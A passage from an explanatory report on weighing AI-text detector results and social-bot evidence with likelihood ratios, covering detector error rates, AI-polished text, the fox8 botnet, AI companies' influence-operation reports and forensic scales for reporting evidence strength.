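A test with no wrong flags is also evidence only about the kinds of writing it included. In the Epoch AI audit, a third detector, Originality.ai, wrongly flagged 16 of 165 passages of fiction but only 3 of 330 passages from blogs and scientific papers. It caught almost all the AI text from simple prompts, so its flag has an LR of about 10 for fiction and about 110 for the rest. Desai and colleagues used more varied documents, including 657 essays by learners of English. If Pangram wrongly flagged none of those essays, that would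 limit its FPR for such writers to about 0.46%. The resulting LR of about 210 is more relevant to an accused language student than 3,200.

The company reports better figures than any of these. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives an FPR of 0.0041% and a miss rate of 0.34%, for an LR of about 24,000. Utomo traces the FPR to 41 wrong flags in a million English web pages. An outside tester would need about 73,000 human texts with no wrong flags to confirm that rate. None of the independent tests in the table is that large, so a cautious panel would use the LR of 3,200, or a lower one from writing more like the disputed text.

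Much of the older evidence describes programs that no longer exist. In a 2023 test, seven detectors wrongly flagged most English-test essays by Chinese students, but Masrour and colleagues list no wrong flags by Pangram 3.3 on the same 91 essays. By the 3/n rule, this limits the FPR only to about 3.3%. The essays have also been public for years, and Pangram itself warns that developers can easily train on public tests. Results from 2024 are almost as dated, because the *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) describes GPT-4 as the most capable model of its day. The report's advice not to use the detector as the sole arbiter of academic integrity still applies.

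Even the 2026 audits go out of date quickly. Pangram planned to keep version 3 available only until 30 September 2026, according to The Decoder (2026). The tests by Karr and colleagues and by Epoch AI used that version, so only the last two rows of the table give results for the detector now in use.

### AI-edited text

The LRs above compare text written entirely by AI with text written by a person unaided, but many accused writers say they wrote a draft and asked a chatbot to improve it. The earlier results from Karr and colleagues covered abstracts from 2013–2015 that Gemini had polished. When they ran the same test on abstracts from 2023–2025, the detectors flagged even more of the polished versions.

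| Abstracts | Pangram flagged | GPTZero flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015, refined by Gemini | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| 2023–2025, refined by Gemini | 80.1% | 48.5% |

Karr and colleagues call the flags on refined abstracts an "AI-assisted false-positive risk" because people wrote the originals. They also point out that the same figures are true positive rates if the refined versions count as AI text. The 64.4% is therefore either an error rate or a detection rate, depending on which two hypotheses are being compared.

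Suppose the rule bans any AI rewriting, so the two hypotheses are that an AI rewrote the abstract and that no AI touched it. Neither detector flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013–2015, so the false positive rate is at most about 0.98%. Pangram flagged 64.4% of the AI-rewritten abstracts, so the likelihood ratio of its flag is at least 64.4% / 0.98%, or 66. For GPTZero it is at least 38. A flag from either detector is therefore strong evidence that the writer broke the rule.

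If the rule permits AI polishing, the panel has to decide whether an AI wrote the abstract or only polished it. A Pangram flag then has an LR of only 1.5, as calculated earlier from the same study, so it hardly helps, even though the score is the same and the detector has made no error.

Adjusting the threshold does not help either. For the later abstracts, raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered the share of refined versions flagged only from 85.1% to 79.8% for Pangram and from 49.4% to 48.2% for GPTZero. Pangram separated refined abstracts from the 2013–2015 originals almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98. It is very good at detecting a model's wording, but no one can tell from that wording who supplied the argument.

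Because Gemini's edits went beyond grammar, these shares overstate the risk for a student who only corrects spelling. Lighter editing caused no flags in a small test by NeurIPS. Detector makers and dataset makers disagree about how much editing makes a human text count as AI prose. Some datasets in the study by Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through a language model, including versions in which the median change was 2% of the words. Pangram labels text "AI-assisted" only when the changes reach a certain size. Desai and colleagues therefore did not score Pangram on such documents, since a correct answer under one definition would be an error under the other.

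Frontier models offer a partial way out, because the instructions ask separately about prose and ideas. If the question is whether an AI wrote an essay or only reworded a person's essay, the verdict on ideas is the useful one. Claude Opus 5.5 judged that an AI supplied the ideas in 93.2% of the fully AI documents and in 2.3% of those where an AI had written or polished a person's ideas:

LR = 93.2% / 2.3% ≈ 41

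This is far more than the 1.5 for a Pangram flag, although the two studies used different documents. Some of the polished texts had changed very little, which makes them easy to tell from fully generated ones. Text that a chatbot wrote from a student's three sentences of notes would be harder to classify. There is little evidence on the opposite case, where a person writes up an AI's ideas in their own words. The collection held only 50 such documents, all short stories, and Opus 5.5 recognised the AI ideas in 64% of them.

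### Mixed labels

A "mixed" label can mean that a person wrote one part and an AI another, or that the detector is unsure. Russell and colleagues combined the "mixed", "possibly AI" and "likely AI" labels from an older version of Pangram into a single mixed category. Allaham and Diakopoulos dropped "possibly AI" from their estimate because they couldn't tell whether it meant joint writing or uncertainty.

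Newer versions separate these meanings better, but the label "mixed" still covers documents that a person may have written almost entirely or hardly at all. Pangram's version 3 documentation gives the label to an example document that is 70% AI-generated, 20% AI-assisted and 10% human. Under the version 4 thresholds, a document that is 15% AI-generated and 85% human is also labeled "mixed".

A mixed label can still be good evidence of some AI involvement. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero labeled any of the 495 human passages in the Epoch AI audit as mixed. If, hypothetically, 30% of essays with some AI paragraphs get the label, its LR is at least 30% / 0.61%, or about 49, for some AI use against none. The label is much weaker evidence that AI wrote most of the essay. To judge that, a panel would have to look at which passages the program marked.

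Allaham and Diakopoulos also ran both detectors on 105 articles from seven websites that a published report had identified as sources of AI-generated "slop". Pangram labelled 58 articles AI, 17 mixed and 30 human. After the researchers sorted the mixed articles into the AI or human group, Pangram had 33 articles in the human group and GPTZero had 32. The detectors agreed that 23 articles were human and disagreed on 19.

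If AI wrote all 105 articles, Pangram missed 31% and GPTZero 30%. Both detectors called 23 of the articles human, but if their misses were independent, that number would be about 10. The detectors may share a weakness, or people may have written some of the articles. The report was about websites rather than single articles, and a site that publishes a lot of AI text can also publish or copy human work. Allaham and Diakopoulos acknowledge that they could not confirm the articles' origin, so 31% is Pangram's miss rate only if AI wrote them all.

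### New models and unfamiliar genres

Detectors can fail on a new model until their makers retrain them. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) describes a test with 100 human abstracts from 2010 and AI versions of the same abstracts. Shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Pangram 3.2 classified 66% of GPT-5.4's abstracts as fully human, though it made no mistakes on the human ones. After an update in May, it caught far more of the GPT-5.4 abstracts.

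The gap mainly reduced the value of a clean result. If the detector passes 66% of AI abstracts and every human one, a clean result has an LR of 0.66 and lowers a prior of 20% only to 14%. If it missed just 1% of AI abstracts, a clean result would lower that prior to about 0.25%. A flag remained useful, with an LR of at least 11 even at the highest FPR consistent with no false positives in 100 human texts. Detectors also miss more AI text when writers try to evade them, which weakens a clean result further.

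Frontier models may have a similar problem with recent writing. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged as AI-generated 0.5% of 812 news articles that were published after both detectors' release and that Pangram 4.1 labelled human, compared with 0.01% of the older human documents. Desai and colleagues could not verify who wrote the articles, so Carbon may have made more errors on unfamiliar news or caught AI articles that Pangram missed.

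Genre also changes the FPR. Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram 3.3 wrongly flagged 0.49% of poems and 0.01% of biomedical papers. Even if it caught every AI text, a flag would have an LR of only about 200 for a poem, compared with 10,000 for a biomedical paper. Some of the other figures rest on few errors. The 0.17% rate for academic writing run through Google Translate comes from one wrong flag in 600 texts, so the true rate could be nearly 0.8%. The company also warns of more false positives on bullet-point lists, instructions, reference sections, templated writing and dense mathematics. A lab report can contain all of these, and a panel should remove them before running the detector.

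In languages other than English, the larger problem is missed AI text. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4 caught 70.8% of AI texts in a collection of non-English texts, and a pass there has an LR of about 0.3. According to Utomo, Pangram's own tests found that it missed 5.3% of AI texts in Urdu and 0.34% in English.

The documentation for Pangram 4.1 places AI translations outside the detector's scope (*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, 2026). If a researcher writes a paper in Portuguese and has a chatbot translate it, the English wording comes from the chatbot but the argument is the researcher's. A flag on that paper may be correct about the wording, but it would not be evidence that the chatbot did the research.

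## Judging accounts from many posts

An account gives an investigator more material than an essay does. It may have hundreds of posts, a record of when each one appeared, a profile, and links to other accounts. People often combine all of this as evidence that the account is "a bot", a word that covers several different claims.

### Three claims about an account

An AI may have written an account's posts, software may run the account, or one operator may control it along with other accounts. Each of these can be true without the others. For example, a paid team can run fifty fake accounts without using any AI. Each claim therefore needs its own hypothesis pair.

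| Claim | Realistic alternative | Most direct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote the posts | The account holder wrote them | Wording, detector scores, accidental chatbot messages |
| Software runs the account | A very active person runs it, perhaps with a scheduling tool | Timing, order of actions, the app that sent the posts |
| One operator controls several accounts | Separate people share an interest | Mutual follows, shared links, creation dates, posts close together in time |

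*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) similarly separates an account's profile and history, its content, and coordinated campaigns. It also argues that researchers should test detectors on people who post as often as bots but don't coordinate with anyone. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of automated accounts post at every hour of the day over a month, compared with 0.5% of ordinary users and 20% of the most active ones. Round-the-clock posting has a likelihood ratio of 120 against an ordinary user but only 3 against a very active one. The second figure is usually the relevant one because people seldom accuse accounts that post little.

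Regularity is another sign that software runs an account. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) measures it by compressing the sequence of an account's actions. If P is a post, R a reply and S a share, PRSPRSPRSPRS shortens to "4 × PRS", while a person's irregular sequence hardly shortens. But a person who schedules posts can produce the same regularity, and a program that chooses its actions at random avoids it.

Accounts can also change hands. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a method that follows a user's writing over time and looks for sudden changes in predictability or sentence structure, which may mean that someone sold or automated the account. Some accounts alternate between a person and an AI. Hypotheses about such accounts have to include dates, because 300 human posts from before a sale would hide the signal in 50 AI posts after it. A sudden change doesn't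 prove a sale, since the owner may have started using a rewriting tool.

### Adding up posts

If a detector's result on each post has an LR of 1.3 in favour of AI, one post raises a prior of 10% to only about 13%. Multiplying the LRs of 50 such posts from one account gives 1.3⁵⁰, or about 500,000, which seems conclusive.

But posts from one account resemble each other. If their scores correlate at 0.2 among human accounts and among AI accounts, the correction factor for correlated indicators is 1 + 49 × 0.2, or 10.8:

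weight of evidence = log₁₀(500,000) / 10.8 ≈ 0.53

This is an LR of about 3.4, which raises the 10% prior to 27%. The table shows what happens with more posts.

| Posts | LRs multiplied | Correct LR, correlation 0.05 | Correct LR, correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| 50 | about 500,000 | 45 | 3.4 |
| 200 | about 6 × 10²² | 120 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | about 10¹¹⁴ | 172 | 3.7 |

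At a correlation of 0.2, no number of posts can be worth more than five independent ones, so the LR never exceeds 1.3⁵, or about 3.7. The evidence levels off because the posts share one person's vocabulary, topics and habits. Fifty posts give a much more accurate estimate of the account's average score than one does, but the investigator needs other accounts run by humans to learn how many people have an average that high.

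Better detectors don't remove the limit if a common innocent explanation covers the whole timeline. If 5% of genuine users run every post through a chatbot to correct or translate it, a timeline worded entirely by AI has a likelihood ratio of at most 20 for a fake person against a real one. Choosing posts selectively weakens the evidence further, because a long timeline will nearly always contain a few wrongly flagged posts. The investigator should fix the sample in advance, for example the latest 100 posts.

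A well-known theoretical result appears to promise more. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, use the example of deciding whether a Twitter account is an AI bot. They describe the gap between human and AI text by the total variation distance, δ, which is 0 if the two sources produce every text with the same probability and 1 if they never produce the same text. For a single text, even the best possible detector is limited to:

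AUC ≤ ½ + δ − δ²/2

If δ is 0.1, the AUC cannot exceed 0.595, which is barely better than guessing. With many independent texts, the gap between the two collections approaches 1. The number of texts needed to reach a target AUC grows in proportion to:

(1/δ²) × ln(1 / (1 − AUC))

Reaching an AUC of 0.95 takes about 300 posts if δ, the total variation distance between the human and AI text distributions, is 0.1, and about 1,200 if δ is 0.05. These figures ignore a constant that the theorem by Chakraborty and colleagues leaves open. They conclude that detection is possible whenever δ is above zero.

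Their second theorem allows for related posts. It sorts them into groups, for example by topic, and adds further terms to the number needed. The main one is:

(1/δ) × sum over groups of (posts in group − 1) × correlation in group

If the posts are all unrelated, this term is zero. If n posts fall into pairs, it is (n/2) × ρ/δ, where ρ is the correlation, and if they all form one group, it is (n − 1) × ρ/δ. In both cases the term grows as the investigator collects more posts. For a single group with a correlation of 0.2 and a δ of 0.1, each new post raises the number of posts required by about two, again ignoring the constant, so collecting more never meets the requirement. A human account's posts come from one person, but the optimistic conclusion also assumes that they are random draws from all human writing. In one of the experiments, a simple classifier's AUC rose from 0.73 with one text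 to 0.97 with two, but the two texts were independent, unlike two posts by the same user.

### The record of bot detectors

Most research on automated accounts has used programs that judge accounts one at a time. The best known is Botometer, from Indiana University, which scores Twitter accounts using more than 1,000 features of their profiles, posts and connections. Many researchers ran it on a list of accounts and counted every account that scored above a chosen threshold as a bot.

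Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested it on 4,134 accounts whose nature was mostly obvious, including members of the US Congress, German members of parliament, and bots that openly described themselves as bots. Its AUC was 0.85. They then adjusted the mixture to match an assumed 15% of bots on Twitter and applied a threshold of 0.76 from an earlier study. Of the flagged accounts, 59% were bots and 41% were people, and the program missed about 80% of the bots. From these figures:

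LR of a flag = (59 / 41) / (15 / 85) ≈ 8

If only 1% of accounts were bots, a flagged account would have about an 8% chance of being a bot. When the German politicians were mixed with the self-described bots, only 24% of flagged accounts were bots, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.8.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also collected the scores daily for three months, and 27.2% of the self-described bots and 7.4% of the German politicians had scores on both sides of the threshold. A researcher's list of bots therefore depended partly on the day they collected the scores.

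Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, went further and argued that counting flagged accounts is circular. The best rule for sorting accounts calls one a bot if:

P(features | bot) / P(features | human) > P(human) / P(bot)

The left side is the LR. If half of all accounts are bots, any LR above 1 is enough. If 15% are, it must exceed 5.7, and if 1% are, it must exceed 99. Choosing a threshold therefore means assuming what share of accounts are bots, which is what the researchers wanted to find out. Correcting the count using the TPR and FPR, as in estimates of AI text, would not work because the FPR varied too much between groups. In 2019 Botometer wrongly flagged 10.5% of NASA-related accounts and 35.9% of the staff of the German news agency dpa.

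Gallwitz and Kreil also checked flagged accounts by hand. An earlier study had reported that 9.9% of the followers of German political parties were social bots. With the same threshold in 2019, they flagged 51.8%, or 270,572 accounts. They examined 109 of these and found no bots. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, which was enough to get a score near the maximum. In a second study, on tweets about vaccines, they examined 121 of the 197,971 flagged accounts. Five used some automation, such as a feed of job advertisements, and none was spreading disinformation.

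Their best guess for the number of bots among the party followers was zero, and they called the whole field "fundamentally flawed". The sample supports a weaker claim, because finding 0 bots in 109 accounts is compatible with a rate of up to 2.8% by the 3/n rule, or about 7,400 of the flagged accounts. They also assumed that a careful human reader would recognise a bot.

Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), including Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, who had worked on Botometer, defended the field in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*. They object that Gallwitz and Kreil judged the field by a single tool, tested it on public figures whose staff often run their accounts, and changed their definition of a bot along the way. For example, the critics counted accounts that automatically post news headlines as human, although many detectors count any automated account as a bot.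 The critics also did not test methods that look for groups of accounts that behave alike.

The objection about definitions is fair, but it doesn't justify the counts, because even if any automation makes an account a bot, only 5 of the 121 vaccine accounts (about 4%) qualify. Cresci and colleagues themselves write that bot detection is "nowhere near to being a solved problem". They explain that bots come in botnets, groups created by one operator that share peculiarities. A detector trained on known botnets learns their peculiarities and may miss a new botnet.

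### The fox8 botnet

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to promote dubious websites. A year earlier, Gallwitz and Kreil had written that they had yet to see a credible malicious social bot. Yang and Menczer found the accounts because the operator's software sometimes mistakenly tweeted ChatGPT's refusals, which often began with ChatGPT identifying itself as an AI language model.

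A search for "as an ai language model" found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. In a sample of 100 of these accounts, 76 were probably people sharing or joking about ChatGPT's answers, so the phrase has to be read in context. A reply telling a stranger that the writer cannot browse Twitter is much stronger evidence than a screenshot of a funny refusal. Even a genuine refusal proves only that a chatbot wrote that one tweet.

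Some of the suspicious accounts could be connected because they kept linking to the same three websites, one of them called fox8.news. All three sites used the same internet address and were registered on 8 and 9 February 2023. The 1,140 accounts that linked to them made up about an eighth of those that had posted the phrase. The sample suggested that about a quarter of the accounts that had posted the phrase were bots, so searching for these links may have found only half of the bots.

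The accounts also followed and answered one another. About 0.2% of the possible pairs within the botnet had a reply between them, compared with 0.016% among the other accounts that had posted the phrase:

LR of a reply = 0.2% / 0.016% ≈ 12

The second group is a good reference population because people who discuss AI are more likely to reply to each other than random users are. But several replies within one circle of friends share a cause, so an investigator can't multiply their LRs. The bots also had unusually uniform follower counts within the botnet, about 14 each, whereas people's follower counts vary widely.

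Judging the accounts one by one failed. Botometer flagged almost none of them as bots, and most were more than seven years old, so an old account was not evidence of a genuine user. GPTZero's 2023 version scored even the refusals near zero. OpenAI's detector at the time recognised the refusals, but its scores for the other tweets spanned the whole range.

Yang and Menczer then averaged the OpenAI scores over each account's tweets. These averages had a mean of 57.7 for the bots (standard deviation 2.6) and 48.6 for human accounts (standard deviation 9.7). They chose the threshold that worked best, 52.7. If the averages are normally distributed, about 97% of the bots and 34% of the people score above it, so the LR is only 2.9 even though each average covers many tweets. The wide spread among people probably reflects differences between writers, which more tweets would not remove.

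The same threshold flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly sampled accounts, or 41%. If nearly all of these accounts belonged to people, the LR was at most about 2.4. Yang and Menczer checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many had only one or two very short tweets, and even "thank you" and "amen" scored above 60. Newer detectors are much more accurate on longer documents, but a two-word post still contains almost no evidence.

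Accidental refusals are also fragile evidence. Yang and Menczer point out that an operator can block them with a simple keyword filter or use a model that doesn't refuse.

### What a company can see in its logs

An outside observer has to judge from the wording whether an AI wrote a post, but the company that runs the model can search its records for the text. Suppose a 30-word comment appears on X three minutes after a chatbot gave a user the same 30 words. This match is very probable if the account posted the chatbot's answer and almost impossible if its owner wrote the comment independently. The likelihood ratio is far higher than any from stylistic evidence, although a comment as short as "so true" could match by chance. The records also include the user's request, which shows whether the chatbot wrote the comment or only corrected it.

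OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts. Users in one cluster wrote in simplified Chinese to request English comments, in the voices of ordinary Americans, that blamed data centres for high electricity bills. The comments then appeared on X. The users also asked for code to automate logins on several platforms, and uploaded a work report on building accounts that would escape detection. These logs bear on all three claims, though a request for code doesn't prove that anyone ran it. A single comment about electricity prices would have looked innocent. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI describes judging patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges with the model.

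The same investigation included several X accounts that claimed ChatGPT had leaked their data. None seemed to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the logs were no help, and OpenAI had to use public evidence, as an outsider would, to connect them to the second cluster. Some had reposted text that the cluster generated, and accounts from both groups had quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. All the accounts quoting it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. OpenAI was the target of the false claims, so it had an interest in the conclusion.

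X suspended all of those quoting accounts, apparently without relying on OpenAI's assessment. The suspensions are further evidence, because X can see login data that outsiders can't. But X may have reacted to the same visible coordination, in which case the suspensions add little. To calculate a likelihood ratio, an investigator would need to know how often X suspends genuine new accounts that behave this way.

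An AI company's logs cover only its own models, so finding no match doesn't show that a person wrote a post. A campaign can also be deceptive without using much AI text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes social media posts, written by ChatGPT, that promoted a supposed research institute. The institute's articles did not come from OpenAI's models, and 34 of a sample of 36 were copies of other people's work. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes another Russian operation, in which much of a fake research centre's output seemed to be original work by local staff who didn't know whom they were working for. A text detector could correctly label those articles as human-written, but that would not show who controlled the centre.

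These reports also can't supply a base rate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026, describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. A moderator's prior based on such reports would reflect how often companies publish rather than how many accounts an AI runs.

### How threat reports word their confidence

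OpenAI's two reports on the Chinese and Russian campaigns describe confidence in words and give no probabilities. The wording mostly depends on the kind of evidence.

| Conclusion | Wording | Evidence described |
|---|---|---|
| Where the second campaign's users were | "very likely originated in Russia" | Requests in Russian, a hidden location, instructions to remove signs of Russian |
| Whether the data-leak accounts belonged to the Chinese campaign | "likely part of the same X network" | Public reposts and timing |
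| Whether the Chinese campaign was connected to an earlier one | "insufficient to conclusively establish" | One account had shared the same images |
| How people in Israel were connected to the fake institute | "not in a position to determine" | Scattered online traces |

The companies are most definite about what their logs record, such as which posts ChatGPT generated. They are more cautious about who the users were, because a log shows the account and connection but not the person using them or that person's employer. OpenAI thought the Chinese users behind the second cluster were likely supporting Communist Party interests, but it could not establish which institution they belonged to.

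The reports' introductions and headings sometimes omit this caution. The Russian report's introduction describes the accounts as "originating in Russia", without the "very likely" that appears a few paragraphs later. The Chinese report calls both networks "PRC-origin" in its headings, while its text says that the accounts "likely originated in China". Quoting only the introduction or a heading therefore overstates the investigators' certainty.

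These phrases also describe how probable OpenAI considers its conclusion after weighing all its evidence and its own unstated prior. They are not likelihood ratios, so an outside investigator can't multiply them into a separate calculation. A journalist who noticed the same reposts on X and treated OpenAI's "likely" as independent confirmation would count those reposts twice.

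## How to report the strength of the evidence

Words such as "likely" mix the evidence with the investigator's prior. Forensic examiners report only the likelihood ratio (LR), and the European guideline sets out how to word it.

### Naming both explanations

In its guideline for member laboratories, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI, 2015) asks examiners to name at least one pair of competing hypotheses, usually one from each side, and to report the likelihood ratio (LR) of the findings. Arès and Ostrum (2026), in *Only a Sith Deals in Absolutes*, give an example with cheques that a company treasurer may have signed. The LR for the treasurer having signed is about 50 for one cheque, 2 for another and below 1 for a third. Under the older practice, the examiner might have felt obliged to call each signature genuine or forged.

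For an essay, the examiner might write, "A flag from this detector is about 15 times more probable if a chatbot wrote the essay than if a student on this course wrote it without AI." The examiner leaves the panel to judge the posterior probability that a chatbot wrote the essay.

The choice of alternative hypothesis matters most. ENFSI warns that the hypothesis that a suspect "has nothing to do with it" may produce the largest LR even when it isn't the one in dispute. The hypothesis that the student used no AI at all often has the same effect. If the student says that a chatbot polished a draft, the examiner has to test that account. If the student says nothing, the examiner can choose the most reasonable alternative and warn that a different one would need a new evaluation. Without any alternative, the examiner can describe the findings but can't say how strong they are.

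The examiner should also keep the same hypotheses after seeing the results. In one of ENFSI's examples, a suspect allegedly kicked in a double-glazed window. The examiner expects to find many glass fragments from both panes on the suspect's clothes but finds only two, from one pane. Switching to the question of whether those two fragments came from the window would be misleading, because a high LR for that question could hide how poorly the finding fits the kick. Similarly, if the accusation is that a chatbot wrote a whole essay and the detector marks two sentences, the examiner still has to ask how often the detector marks so little of a fully generated essay.

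The Forensic Science Regulator distinguishes observations from opinions, which is also useful when reporting detector results. "I found none of the material" is a fact, while "None of the material was present" may not be. Similarly, "The program flagged 13 of 15 windows" is a fact about a test, while "AI wrote 87% of the essay" is an opinion.

### A scale in words

Examiners may report the LR as a number, in words, or both. ENFSI requires them to decide on the number first, then look up the corresponding words, and to indicate the LR's order of magnitude in the report. The table shows ENFSI's scale, with examples from earlier sections and the posterior that each LR gives from a prior of 1%.

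| LR | Support for the first hypothesis | Example | Posterior from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | | 1% |
| 2–10 | Weak | 6.5, for ten related signs after correction | 6% |
| 10–100 | Moderate | 67, for a flag after a clean test on 200 human texts | 40% |
| 100–1,000 | Moderately strong | 900, for a flag with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.1% | 90% |
| 1,000–10,000 | Strong | 3,200, for a flag after a clean test on 9,687 human texts | 97% |
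| 10,000–1,000,000 | Very strong | 24,000, from Pangram's own error rates | 99.6% |
| Above 1,000,000 | Extremely strong | | Above 99.99% |

A human author can therefore still be more probable even when the evidence gives "moderate support" for AI authorship. If the LR is below 1, the examiner inverts it and reports support for the other hypothesis. For example, the record of gradual work has an LR of 1/12, so the examiner reports an LR of 12, which is moderate support for the student being the author.

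The limits are approximate, since an LR of 999 is practically the same as one of 1,001. The ENFSI scale has no entry for LRs between 1 and 2, such as Pangram's LR of 1.5 for generated against polished abstracts. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) includes an adapted version of the scale that treats LRs between 0.5 and 2 as no support for either side.

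A laboratory should use one scale for all its evidence, so that "strong" means the same for a DNA profile as for a shoe print. Universities could do the same for detector results and teachers' impressions. Reports still need the numbers, because verbal ratings can't be multiplied to combine findings. Two independent findings of "moderate support" could have a combined LR anywhere from 100 to 10,000.

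"Inconclusive" can also mean two things. The findings may be about equally probable under both hypotheses, so the LR is near 1 and the examiner knows the evidence doesn't help. Or the examiner may not know enough to assign an LR, in which case the evidence could be strong in either direction. The examiner should state which meaning applies.

### The dispute over the expert's number

In 2017 two statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) challenged this practice. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, described it as a hybrid equation:

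juror's posterior odds = juror's prior odds × expert's LR

Bayes' rule tells one person how to update a belief. It gives no reason, they argue, for a juror to adopt an LR that contains someone else's choices. One such choice is how to weight the innocent explanations, because the denominator of the LR is an average over all of them:

P(E | H₂) = w₁ × P(E | explanation 1) + w₂ × P(E | explanation 2) + …

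The weights can change the LR a lot, as with the tag that ChatGPT adds to web addresses. Its LR was about 16 when 5% of people who write their own text search for sources with ChatGPT. With the other invented figures unchanged, it is about 77 if the share is 1% and about 4 if it is 20%. An expert who reports only 16 leaves out that it depends on a guess about this share.

NIST illustrated the problem with two experts who both reason correctly but report likelihood ratios of 50 and 500. From a prior of 1%, these give posterior probabilities of 34% and 83%.

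Lund and Iyer's remedy is an "uncertainty pyramid", in which the analyst calculates the likelihood ratio (LR) under every model that fits the data reasonably well, then shows how the range narrows with each added assumption. They tried this on simulated fingerprints, using a program that scores the similarity of two prints. Among 100,000 pairs from different fingers, the highest score was 36. For scores of 37 and 38, the data therefore gave a lower limit on the LR but no upper limit. The same is true of a flag from a detector that made no wrong flags in its test.

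Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, called this a straw man argument. They wrote that nobody asks jurors to substitute the expert's LR for their own. Jurors hear the expert explain it and lawyers challenge it, and can then accept, reject or change it. They also argued that there is no true LR, because an LR describes what a person knows. They agreed that analysts should test how sensitive an LR is to its assumptions, and said that good experts already do. They worried that experts without enough data would feel free to return to flat statements such as "match", which involve the same judgements but hide them. A party in an Australian case used Lund and Iyer's argument 11 days after it was published.

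Some lawyers also object that LRs "usurp the jury's function" and conflict with the presumption of innocence. Sallavaci replies in *Algorithms on Trial* (2025) that these lawyers misunderstand the expert's role, which leaves the verdict to the jury.

The two sides disagree more about theory than practice, since both want the expert to show how the LR changes with the assumptions. The defenders rely partly on cross-examination to bring this out. A student before a university panel may have no lawyer or rival expert, so the report itself has to give the range of LRs. This is especially important if the rates are guesses. Morrison and colleagues cite a study in which handwriting examiners misjudged how common certain features were by an average of 20 percentage points. If a sign appears in 90% of chatbot essays, and a teacher thinks 5% of students show it when 25% do, the teacher will calculate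 an LR of 18 when the correct figure is 3.6.

### How people understand a likelihood ratio

Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers on experiments that presented LRs to members of the public, students or legal professionals. Many of the experiments recorded people's odds before and after they heard the evidence. Dividing the later odds by the earlier ones gives the LR they in effect used. For example, someone whose odds rise from 1:4 to 2:1 has used an LR of 8.

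People nearly always used a much weaker LR than the expert gave them. After hearing an LR of one million, the typical participant often used one below 10. People may reasonably doubt the method or the expert, so this need not be a misunderstanding. Participants also seemed to sort LRs into two classes. In one experiment, LRs of 5 and 55 led to about the same final beliefs. LRs of 550, 5,500 and 550,000 had a larger effect, but it was about the same for all three.

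When a report describes a small LR only in words, some people take "weak support" for one side as support for the other. In one study, 64% of participants did this when they read only the words, 32% when they also saw the whole verbal scale, and 13% when they read a number. A panel that reads only "weak support for AI authorship" might therefore count it in the student's favour.

Explaining the mathematics helped little. In an experiment with video testimony, 7 of 232 people who heard an explanation updated their odds correctly, compared with 2 of 272 who didn't. These counts leave out people who started at even odds, because for them the right answer and the prosecutor's fallacy give the same result. Among those who heard the explanation, 13% committed the fallacy, compared with 17% of those who didn't. In another study, a chart converting priors to posteriors did not bring people's updates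 closer to the likelihood ratio of 25 they had heard.

The review concludes that existing research can't show which format people understand best. None of the 17 papers tested sentences such as "much more probable if a chatbot wrote it". Morrison and colleagues recommend that future experiments focus on numbers and use words only to supplement them. Until those experiments are done, giving a number with a full sentence and the whole scale is a sensible choice, mainly because it reduces the risk that people mistake weak evidence for a claim as evidence against it.

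### What "87% AI" can mean

Detector users usually get a percentage rather than an LR or a sentence. For each possible meaning of 87%, the table gives the LR, if that number alone is enough to calculate it, and the posterior in a class where AI wrote 5% of the essays.

| What the 87% is | LR | Posterior from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of windows flagged, such as 13 of 15 | Unknown | Unknown |
| The program's uncalibrated confidence in its label | Unknown | Unknown |
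| A calibrated probability, assuming a 50% prior | 6.7 | 26% |
| A calibrated probability, assuming a 90% prior | 0.74 | 4% |

In the last row, a score of 87% is evidence for a human author. The developers would have calibrated the score on a collection in which AI wrote 90% of the texts, so the program's estimate before reading a text would be 90%, slightly higher than 87%.

For the first two rows, the user needs comparison texts. Lund and Iyer suggest that an expert whose number can't serve as a true LR should treat it as a ranking score and report how it compares with the scores of known cases. Suppose a university runs the detector on 200 chatbot essays and 400 essays that students wrote without AI. The detector gives a score of 80% or more to 150 of the chatbot essays and 6 of the student essays, so a flag at that threshold has an LR of 75% / 1.5%, or 50. But most chatbot essays score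 close to 100%. Only 10 of them score between 80% and 90%, compared with 4 student essays, so a score in that range has an LR of 5% / 1%, or 5.

The LR of 50 is correct for someone who knows only that the detector flagged the essay, but too high for someone who knows that the score was 87%. The LR of 5 is very uncertain because there are so few essays in the band. A report should therefore state whether its LR describes the flag or the score band.

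### Two reports on one essay

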